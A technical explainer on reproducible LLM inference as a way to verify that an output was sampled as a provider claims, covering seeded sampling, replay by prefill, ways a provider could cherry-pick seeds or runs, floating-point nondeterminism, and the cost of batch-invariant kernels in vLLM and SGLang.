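# Reproducible inference as proof that an AI output was sampled as claimed

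## What it means to show that an output was sampled as claimed

Reproducible inference means running a language model so that someone else can repeat the run later and get the same text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. A formula computes all of this randomness from a single starting number, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore, in principle, repeat the draws and check a claim about where a text came from.

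Suppose a company publishes a model's answer to a hard question and says that the answer is one ordinary sample from a named model. This claim could be false in several ways. The company may have run the model a million times and published the answer it liked best. It may have used a copy that was cheaper to run because its weights were rounded to fewer bits, or a copy that had been trained further. Someone may also have edited a sentence by hand. A reader can rarely tell from the answer alone whether any of these happened.

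The provider is the company that runs the model and claims that an output was produced in a stated way. The verifier tests that claim by recomputing some or all of the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses "specification" for the full statement of what the provider claims to have run: the model's weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. The specification should also include the exact prompt. The verifier then judges whether any disagreement between the two results is harmless numerical noise or a sign that the provider departed from the specification. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which considers how rival states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI development, writes the claim as f(x) = y. The verifier can run f again, or the provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic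 certificate that the computation was correct, which keeps the input secret but takes far more computation to produce.

### How the software draws a token

For each token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them, the model computes a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With ℓᵢ for the logit of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

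pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest logits, so at 0.5 the third token's probability falls to 0.010. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and at temperature 2 the third token's probability is 0.159.

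Most services also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains why in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it.

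Anyone repeating these steps needs to know their order. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. Karvonen and colleagues' published algorithm filters first and then applies the temperature. With the three tokens above, temperature 2 and p = 0.9, filtering first removes the third token, because the other two already hold 0.934 of the probability. Applying the temperature first lowers their share to 0.841, so the third token stays in. Both procedures can be described as "temperature 2, top-p 0.9", but only the one that applies the temperature first can produce the third token.

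Once the probabilities are in their final form, the software makes the draw, and there are two common ways of doing it.

The inverse transform lays the tokens end to end along a line of length 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The seed supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the token whose stretch contains u is picked. In the example, the boundaries between tokens are at 0.490 and 0.934, so u = 0.62 picks the second token. Aboulalaâ points out that the order of the tokens doesn't affect their probabilities. However, a repetition that uses a different order can pick a different token for the same u. If the three tokens are placed in the opposite order, u = 0.62 picks the token that was originally first.

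With the Gumbel-max trick, the software draws a separate noise value for every token, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the largest sum. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. To generate each value, the software draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u). For example, u values of 0.477, 0.515 and 0.192 give noise values of 0.30, 0.41 and −0.50.

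| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Logit plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.490 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| Second | 1.9 | 0.444 | 0.41 | 2.31 |
| Third | 0 | 0.066 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The second token wins by 0.01, although the first was more probable and would have won under most other noise values that favour neither token.

A short proof shows that taking the maximum reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. The noisy score of token i lies below x with probability exp(−e^(sᵢ − x)), where sᵢ = ℓᵢ / T. For token i to win with a score of x, its own score must equal x and all the others must fall below it. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives e^(sᵢ − x) · exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens. Integrating over all x gives e^(sᵢ) / S, which is the softmax probability.

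Karvonen and colleagues note that most modern inference engines, including the widely used open-source vLLM, sample by Gumbel-max because it suits GPUs better, while some other software, such as HuggingFace's, uses the inverse transform. Any given token has the same probability under both methods, but the two usually produce different texts from the same seed, so a specification also has to name the sampler.

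A model generates a text by repeating this step, adding each chosen token to the input for the next. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) states formally that once the table of noise values is fixed, with one value for each position and vocabulary entry, sampling is a deterministic map from that table to a text. In vLLM, according to *Break Step* (2026), a request that carries a seed gets its own random number generator. Its noise depends only on the seed, the step and the token's number in the vocabulary, so other customers' requests do not affect it.

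### What replay tests

Replay means recomputing an output, or the model's scores for it, from the specification. Because the text already exists, the verifier does not have to generate it again token by token. The model can process the prompt and answer together in one parallel pass, called prefill, which returns the logits for every position. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of ordinary generation. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded noise to the logits and checks whether the provider's reported token has the largest sum.

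The check needs the noise because prefill returns genuine logits for any text, including text a person typed. A provider could therefore write an answer by hand, run the right model over it, and report genuine internal values. Karvonen and colleagues say that such values establish "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation, because they show that the model can process the text but not that its sampler produced it. In the three-token example, suppose the provider reports the third token. Its probability of 0.066 is unremarkable, since about one draw in fifteen would produce it. With the stated noise, however, the token falls 2.81 short of the winner, a gap too large for any plausible rounding error to explain.

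So a replay checks the sampling procedure and doesn't use the probability of the finished text, which would be poor evidence anyway. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.45, has a total probability of about 2 in 10³⁵, and every honestly sampled text of that length is similarly improbable. The probability also wouldn't reveal selection, because the best answer out of a million is still something the model might well have written on its first try. In some systems, nobody can compute the probability. If a model reasons privately before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, while replay needs only the line the model followed.

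An honest sampler does not have to compute probabilities. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that works through the vocabulary in blocks, adds noise to each block's logits and keeps only the highest sum so far. It samples exactly from the softmax distribution without computing the softmax. A verifier with the same noise can still check each token.

### The argument in five premises

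The conclusion worth having is that an output which replays correctly is an ordinary sample from the claimed model, and that the provider neither selected nor altered it. A correct replay does not establish this alone. The argument needs five premises:

1. The weights and settings that produced the output are the ones the specification names.
2. The verifier can repeat the computation closely enough to tell harmless rounding from a real departure.
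3. The provider did not choose the seed with the output in view.
4. The provider did not drop unfavourable runs from the record.
5. The outputs that the verifier checks represent the ones that nobody checks.

Replay directly tests the weights and settings, because a different model given the same sampling noise eventually picks a different token, though this can take many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95% of tokens still matched when the misconfiguration was minor, so a short answer that replays perfectly is weak evidence that the model wasn't slightly degraded to cut costs.

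Whether the computation repeats closely enough depends on engineering. In the example, if the verifier's machine computes the second logit as 1.88 instead of 1.90, the first token is selected instead. If the verifier is generating the text afresh, all the later text may differ too. Cankaya obtained bit-identical results on unmodified software when the hardware, software and number of requests in a batch all matched, except for a few kernels (small GPU programs) that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

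Replaying an output does not reveal how the provider chose the seed. If a model gives a certain answer once in 100,000 draws, a provider who tries a million seeds will find it about ten times and can publish any of those seeds, and the answer will replay exactly, down to the last token. A clean replay therefore proves that the model can give that answer, but not that it tends to.

Dropping runs also has the same effect. Suppose a trusted third party picks ten seeds, and the provider runs all ten but reports only the three that turned out well. All three replay correctly, and nothing in them shows that the other seven exist. The verifier therefore needs an independent count of the runs.

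The last premise matters only when the claim covers outputs that nobody replayed, as a provider's claims about its service nearly always do. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case where the premise fails. At temperature zero, the noise has no effect and the software picks the token with the highest logit, so a customer who has an open model's weights can check a provider's answers without knowing any seed. A dishonest provider could serve temperature-zero requests properly and use a degraded model for all others.

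Outputs can also mislead as a group without anyone intending it. *Break Step* describes how vLLM's batch interface applies one set of sampling settings to every prompt. If the settings include a seed, every prompt gets the same noise. Each answer is still an ordinary draw on its own, but the answers are not independent, and a quirk of the noise can affect all of them. When a model was trained repeatedly on its own outputs under the same noise, the sampling error acted as a fixed bias that the next round of training reinforced. A verifier who treats a thousand such answers as independent evidence will be overconfident.

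### Departures that nobody intended

Most documented departures from specification are accidents rather than fraud. In August and September 2025, three separate faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them, drawing on the company's postmortem. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. Misconfigured servers running on Google's TPU chips corrupted token generation in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and in Sonnet 4 until September 2. A hidden compiler bug disrupted approximate top-k selection, which affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

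Two of the three faults were a server misconfiguration that put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and a compiler bug that stopped the most likely tokens from being sampled. An unofficial summary of the postmortem, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, distinguishes them, but Karvonen and colleagues describe them as a single bug. Anthropic responded to the compiler bug by switching from approximate to exact top-k.

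Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the earliest of the problems to August 5 and denies that the company ever lowers quality on purpose. Willison's *Anthropic*, a short note on the postmortem, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why the problems took a month to sort out. The company's evaluations missed them partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", and its privacy controls kept engineers from looking at the conversations that had gone wrong. Replay should help with the evaluations, because it compares tokens one at a time and a later recovery does not hide a mistake. It would not help with privacy, because whoever replays a conversation needs the prompt.

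Open-weight models add another difficulty because anyone can download and serve them, so many companies run what is nominally the same model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of one such model, Kimi K2, began testing the vendors that sell access to it. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* benchmark sends each vendor 4,000 requests and checks when the model calls an external tool. The similarity score combines the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the vendor also made. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors scored only 61 to 72%.

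That is less bad than it sounds, because the official service averaged only 84% against itself on K2 0905 and 76% on K2 Thinking in the results of November 15, 2025. Moonshot AI therefore set the minimum score for an acceptable vendor at 80% and 73%. Two vendors fell short on each version. Some missed narrowly, such as one that scored 72.22% against a minimum of 73%, but another scored 50.60% against a minimum of 80%.

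vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a failure in vLLM's own engine, which at first produced 218 valid tool calls where its engineers expected more than 1,200. The fault was in the software, not the model's weights. The software had left out the marker for the start of the model's turn and had turned empty messages into bits of stray code inside the prompt. A parser was also discarding calls whose labels had a slightly unusual form. After the repairs, the similarity score was 83.57%, about what the official service scores against itself. Because software can introduce such errors into the prompt, a specification should record the exact sequence of tokens that went into the model, not just the words the user typed.

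Only 76% of the tool calls from vLLM were still well formed, against 100% from Moonshot AI, whose service includes a component that blocks any token that would lead to a tool the user has not offered. The official output therefore also depends on more than the published weights, and a verifier who left that component out of the specification would flag the developer's own service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark results that users reported for K2 Thinking to misused sampling parameters. The company now enforces temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 in thinking mode.

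Benchmarks like this one compare answers that come from different random draws, so even a perfect vendor reaches only 76 or 84%, and a modest fault can go undetected in the remainder. Using the same seed removes most of that variation. When Karvonen and colleagues gave provider and verifier the same seed, more than 98% of individual tokens matched exactly, and the remaining mismatches came from small differences in the logits.

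## Why the same seed can give different text

Those small differences begin with rounding. A computer stores a fractional number with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation to fit. Suppose it keeps three significant decimal digits, so that 1234 becomes 1230. Adding 4 to 1230 twice gives 1230, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. So (1230 + 4) + 4 and 1230 + (4 + 4) differ by 10, although the exact sum is 1238 in both cases. Floating-point addition, which computers use for fractions, is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

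Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or a little over two decimal digits. With so few digits, rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, more than half that gap, so adding them first and then 1.0 gives 1.0078. If they are added to 1.0 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1.0. FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, gives the same total in both orders. But order can change the last bits of an FP32 sum too, as it does with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding eight numbers in 10,000 random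 orders and getting 102 different totals.

A reduction is an operation that adds many numbers into one, and a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, performs reductions constantly. Most of them are in matrix multiplications. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested multiplications from an 8-billion-parameter model in which each output number is the sum of 4,096 or 14,336 products. Every logit is also such a sum. Attention, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one, adds up contributions from all the tokens it draws on, and normalisation layers average the squares of thousands of values. If several GPUs share the model, they also have to add their partial results together (*LLM-42*, 2026).

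The order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work. A data-centre GPU has a hundred or more cores, and a kernel is fast only when most of them are busy. When the GPU processes many requests together, in a batch, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. With few requests, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial totals at the end. In the three-digit example, a core that does the whole sum from left to right gets 1230. If one core takes the 1230 and another takes the two 4s, the partial totals are 1230 and 8, and the result is 1240.

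### Three kinds of repeatability

Engineers who call a system deterministic may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others. The weakest is run-to-run repeatability, which means that the same machine produces the same bits when it reruns an entire batch, including every user's requests. A batch-invariant system produces the same bits for a request no matter how many other requests the GPU processes with it. A portable system produces the same bits on a different GPU model or with different software.

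NVIDIA's CCCL software libraries let programmers choose how repeatable a reduction should be. By default, the result is the same on every run if the input, the GPU and the division of the work are the same. The kernel adds the numbers in a fixed tree, so the timing of the threads (the parallel strands of a GPU program) has no effect. A stricter setting gives identical results on different GPUs but takes 20 to 30% longer on large inputs. A looser setting is faster but doesn't guarantee repeatable results. None of the settings concerns batch size.

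Run-to-run repeatability is of little use to a verifier who replays one request alone. The provider's GPU was probably processing other customers' requests at the same time, so the verifier is running a different computation, often on different hardware.

### Thread timing or server load?

The usual explanation for irreproducible output, which Thinking Machines considers incomplete, is that threads finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU can let each core add its partial total to a shared sum as soon as it is done, an operation called an atomic add, so the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues offer this explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes their passage as an example of the common view.

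Atomic adds can make a computation give different results on identical input. Cooper and colleagues tested a matrix multiplication that used them, running it 50 times on the same input for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. For 15 of the combinations, all 50 results were different. When they made the kernel combine the partial totals in a fixed order, all 50 runs gave the same result, and the kernel was slightly faster.

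Thinking Machines replies that language models hardly ever need atomic adds. Most libraries avoid them because doing so barely affects speed, and the forward pass (the computation that turns the tokens so far into logits) normally contains none. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical bits every time, although the GPU was rounding and running many threads in parallel. Thinking Machines attributes the variation to the load on the server. The number of requests that arrive together determines the batch size, which determines how the kernels split their sums and therefore how they round. A customer can't see the other requests, so the result looks random to them, even though the server would repeat it exactly if it received the same requests in the same batches.

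To isolate the effect of batch size, Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied only the first row of the first matrix by the second. Mathematically, the first row of the result is the same in both cases, but on the GPU the two versions differed by as much as 1669.25. Errors in a real model are far smaller. This one is large because the matrices' entries run from −1000 to 1000. If a core adds the products in order, the running total climbs to about a billion before negative products bring it back below two million. Near a billion, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, and thousands of roundings on that scale can add up to a difference of this size.

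These differences are still large enough to change the text. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Temperature zero removes sampling noise, so the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times. All of them shared the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same, which is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences in this setup.

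Cooper and colleagues tested cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, at 12 batch sizes between 1 and 64. At 11 of them, a request's results differed from those it got when run alone, for every matrix shape and GPU they tried. Cankaya also found that adding other requests to a batch generally changed the output. In prefill, however, the differences shrank as the texts grew longer and disappeared above 4,000 tokens, presumably because a long text keeps the GPU busy by itself.

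However, the forward pass is not always repeatable from run to run. *BlockLock* (2026) reports two different texts from four greedy (temperature-zero) runs of Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU, with the same prompt and nothing else in the batch. The cause was the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and with that kernel disabled, all runs matched bit for bit. Kernels like this are a worse problem for replay than varying load, because nobody can deliberately repeat a race between threads, whereas a provider can record which requests shared a batch.

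### How one flipped token spreads

A rounding error affects the text only if it changes which token wins. In the earlier three-token example, the second token won by only 0.01, so an error that lowered its logit by 0.02 changed the winner. With these three logits, the same error changes the winner in only about one draw in 200. But if every step of a 500-token text were like this one, the text would stay the same only about 8% of the time.

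After a token flips, the noise at later positions stays the same, but the software adds it to logits computed from a different text, so the two versions rarely match again. A verifier avoids this cascade by scoring the provider's text with prefill, because each position is then computed from the tokens the provider reported and a flip appears as a single mismatch.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs in BF16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In logits, "know" led by 0.125 in the first run, and the two words were practically tied in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the word.

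How often tokens flip depends on how often the top two logits are close and how far the logits shift. Cooper and colleagues measured both for three models at temperature zero, on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The top logit's lead over the next had a median of 4 to 19, depending on the model, but was less than 0.1 for about 1% of tokens. In BF16, changing the type of GPU moved the lead by a median of 0.063.

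For leads below 0.1, the share of tokens with a lead smaller than x is roughly ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size d flips a token only if it is larger than the lead and also in the right direction, which is true half the time. The probability of a flip is therefore about

p = ½ρd

for each token, and 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ for a text of L tokens. With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.063, p is about 0.3%, and a text of 500 tokens changes 79% of the time. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation with the full distributions of leads and shifts, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5. The formula also implies that extra precision never removes flips altogether. Cutting the error to a tenth cuts the flips to a tenth.

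In BF16, 31 to 100% of the benchmark problems produced different texts on at least one pair of GPU types, and the texts split after 65 to 208 tokens on average. On a single GPU, where only the mix of requests in each batch changed, 6 to 25% of the comparisons between runs differed for ten of the twelve model-benchmark pairings, and none differed for the other two. These percentages are hard to compare because a problem counts as different across GPUs if any of several pairs of runs differ. The logits allow a cleaner comparison. On a single GPU, the lead was bit-identical for 95 to 99% of tokens, whereas switching GPUs changed it for most tokens. Server load may explain why a service gives one customer different answers to the same question, but for a verifier with different hardware, the change of GPU is a bigger problem than batch size.

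Different software causes mismatches too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention software inside one inference engine, and the text changed for 39 to 55% of prompts. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares four complete engines on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored between 78.38 and 78.62% in three of them and 74.07% in the fourth, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by at most 0.22 points. A gap of more than four points may not be due to rounding alone. Verma cites a survey in which Pape and colleagues traced such gaps partly to rounding and partly to the engines' different default settings.

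Some mismatches come from differences in the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight start from different prompts. Cooper and colleagues saw up to 37.6% apparent divergence in a case that would otherwise have shown none, until they held the date constant.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. If two experts have almost equal scores at the cutoff, a rounding error can also swap one for the other. The two have different weights, so the swap changes the layer's output by far more than the original error.

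In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 maths problems in the inference engine SGLang, then ran the same texts through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' probabilities, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model without experts. The mixture-of-experts model also had about ten times as many cases as Qwen3-8B where one program gave a token more than twice the probability that the other did.

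When Ma and colleagues made Megatron use the same experts that SGLang had used, the divergence fell by half, to 0.00075, so the switched experts caused most of the extra divergence. Two runs of the same engine should diverge less than SGLang and Megatron did, because those two use different kernels for almost everything. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so switched experts may account for some of its 80 answers about Feynman.

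### Computing in 32-bit precision

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) is the fullest study of how these effects change benchmark results. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five maths and programming benchmarks. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model ran at temperature zero in 12 configurations, one for every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Yuan and colleagues ran every configuration in BF16, in FP32 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits.

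The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave these results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and on the 500 problems of MATH500:

| Precision | Standard deviation of AIME accuracy | Standard deviation of AIME answer length | MATH500 problems with differing texts | Average position of first split on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 99.6% | token 65 |
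| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 86.0% | token 395 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% | token 1,826 |

The 9-point figure is large partly because AIME has so few problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so the deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the deviation was only 1.04 points. The two models that do not reason at length varied less on AIME, by under 2 points in BF16. Their answers were far shorter, with a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768, which left fewer chances for a flip.

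To separate the effects of the hardware settings, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the top token's probability varied before the texts split. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased the variation on L40S GPUs but had no consistent effect on A100s. Batches of 32 usually gave less variation than batches of 8, and L40S GPUs slightly less than A100s. Precision mattered far more than any of these. Moving from BF16 to FP16 usually cut the variation by a factor of six to nine, close to the factor of eight that FP16's three extra binary digits should give.

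Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged the accuracy over several answers to each problem. These averages barely depended on the configuration. With four answers per problem on MATH500, their standard deviation across configurations was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16. On AIME, with 64 answers per problem, it was below 0.9 points at every precision, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it was higher in FP32 than in BF16. Rounding seems to affect which answer the model gives much more than how often the model is right. An output that was sampled as claimed but fails to replay because of rounding is therefore still, for most purposes, an ordinary sample from the model. However, a verifier who sees only two different texts cannot tell whether rounding or dishonesty caused the mismatch.

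Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for greedy runs that other people need to reproduce, but it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. They therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts differed between configurations. Both the provider and the verifier must use LayerCast, because a verifier who recomputes a BF16 output in FP32 removes their own rounding errors but not the provider's.

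Even with full FP32, the two reasoning models still produced differing texts for 24% and 30% of problems on the hardest programming benchmark. When Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on their three GPU types, at most 0.51% of problems differed, and none did for seven of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. However, the underlying numbers almost never matched exactly. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical for only 4.0% of tokens between the A100 and the L40S, because cuBLAS still adds in a different order on each type of GPU. LayerCast is also slow, since the GPU has to read full 32-bit copies of the weights from memory. Kernels that Cooper and colleagues wrote with a fixed order of addition ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast. FP32 therefore helps a verifier who compares tokens, but one who wants identical bits has to control the order of addition.

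## Computing each request the same way whatever else is in the batch

According to Thinking Machines, if a verifier wants identical bits, the order in which the GPU adds up the numbers for one request must not depend on how many other requests share the pass. The order may depend on the request itself, and it may differ between sums in the model. A kernel can add 4,096 numbers in one order and 14,336 in another, as long as it adds each set of 4,096 the same way in a batch of one and in a batch of 200.

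The requirement assumes that requests affect one another only through rounding. This is true of most models, but *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. Some servers divide intermediate values by a scale factor and then convert them to FP8, an 8-bit format. If the software computes a single factor from the whole batch, unusually large values in one request change how the values in every other request are rounded, and no order of addition can prevent this. To avoid the problem, the software needs a separate factor for each token, or one fixed in advance.

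Operations that handle each number separately aren't affected by the rest of the batch, because they add nothing up. The operations that do involve sums are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, listed from easiest to hardest to make independent of the batch.

### Normalisation

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation layer, works on one row of numbers per token. It divides each number by the square root of the row's mean square, then multiplies it by a learned weight. In the batch-invariant version, one core adds up all the squares in a row. If there are more rows than cores, each core works through several rows in turn and still adds the squares within each row in the same order.

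Keeping each row on one core leaves most of a GPU idle when the batch is small. During generation, each request contributes one new token per step, so four requests make four rows and occupy only four of an H100's 132 cores. An ordinary kernel would split the rows to use more cores, but Thinking Machines suggests accepting the idle ones, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every row the same way at all batch sizes, which wastes work on large batches. *LLM-42* reports that Thinking Machines' normalisation kernel was up to 50% slower than the standard one.

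### Matrix multiplication

GPUs compute a matrix product in rectangular tiles. In the batch-invariant kernel, one core computes the complete sum for every number in its tile. With tiles of 128 by 128, a product with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has only 64 tiles, so more than half of the H100's cores would be idle. In such cases, ordinary kernels divide each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K, which the batch-invariant kernel cannot use.

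Tensor cores, the GPU's units for multiplying matrices, multiply whole blocks of numbers in a single instruction and add up the products inside the hardware. Different instructions may add in different orders. A fast library picks the instruction to suit the batch, because an instruction built for 256 rows wastes seven-eighths of its work on a batch of 32. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. Thinking Machines instead compiled one configuration, with one tile size and one instruction, and used it for every batch.

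Thinking Machines' kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS, and the loss was larger for very small batches. Other measurements show much larger losses. For a multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, *LLM-42* reports a peak of 194 trillion operations per second with Thinking Machines' kernel and 527 trillion with cuBLAS, a loss of 63%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap grew with the length of the sums and reached a factor of 36 in the worst case. A full generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Some of this gap comes from unfinished engineering, since the kernel that *LLM-42* measured doesn't use several features of newer GPUs that cuBLAS relies on.

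### Attention

For attention, the server caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. The order in which it adds numbers can therefore depend on how it split the request, as well as on how many requests it is handling.

Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two sets separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs four blocks and divides the tokens differently. Thinking Machines solves this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so the kernel always works on one continuous sequence.

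Attention also can't avoid splitting its sums as easily as the other two operations. A request that is generating text has only one new token per step, and a single core would take a long time to process a very long cache. Kernels usually divide the text evenly into as many splits as will fill the GPU, for example 1,000 tokens into four splits of 250. Under heavier load, the kernel might use two splits of 500, which would change the result. Fixing the number at four would not be enough, because if the server processed 1,200 tokens in one pass, the boundaries would move to 300, 600 and 900, and the sum for the 1,000th token would be grouped differently.

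Thinking Machines fixes the size of each split instead. With splits of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text has three full splits and one of 232. The boundaries always fall at 256, 512 and 768, and a longer text only adds splits at the end.

The scheduler also has to cut prompts only at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example from SGLang, which processes long prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second. With a split size of 2,048, the chunk would end 144 tokens into the second prompt's second split, and the position of that cut would depend on the first prompt's length. In its deterministic mode, SGLang ends chunks only at multiples of 2,048, so those 144 tokens go into the next chunk.

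### What the deterministic modes cost

The kernels Thinking Machines used to get 1,000 identical answers about Feynman also slowed the server. With Qwen3-8B on one GPU, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds in standard vLLM and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% more than the standard time.

SGLang's deterministic mode followed in September 2025. LMSYS tested it on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. In the hardest test, which mixed prompts cut from the same long text, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt. The deterministic mode produced only one output per prompt in every test. With the two faster attention kernels, it took 24 to 46% longer than the normal mode, averaging 34%. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

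Deterministic inference causes a greater slowdown for larger models under heavier traffic. Xin and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s and measured the median time per output token. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as standard SGLang, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long as standard vLLM. The highest ratios come from overloaded servers, where a slower system also builds up a longer queue.

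The slowdown also affects customers who never asked for determinism. *LLM-42* reports that a server generating 931 tokens a second for 11 requests dropped to about 415 when one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. To offer replayable answers to some customers without slowing the others, a provider would need separate servers or a different method.

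vLLM's mode was still in beta in November 2026, but it ran on much more hardware than before. In an earlier version of its documentation, vLLM required an NVIDIA H-series or B-series GPU. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now also covers NVIDIA's A100 generation and chips from AMD and Intel, and vLLM supports some of Huawei's Ascend chips through a custom library. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and much of the Qwen3 family.

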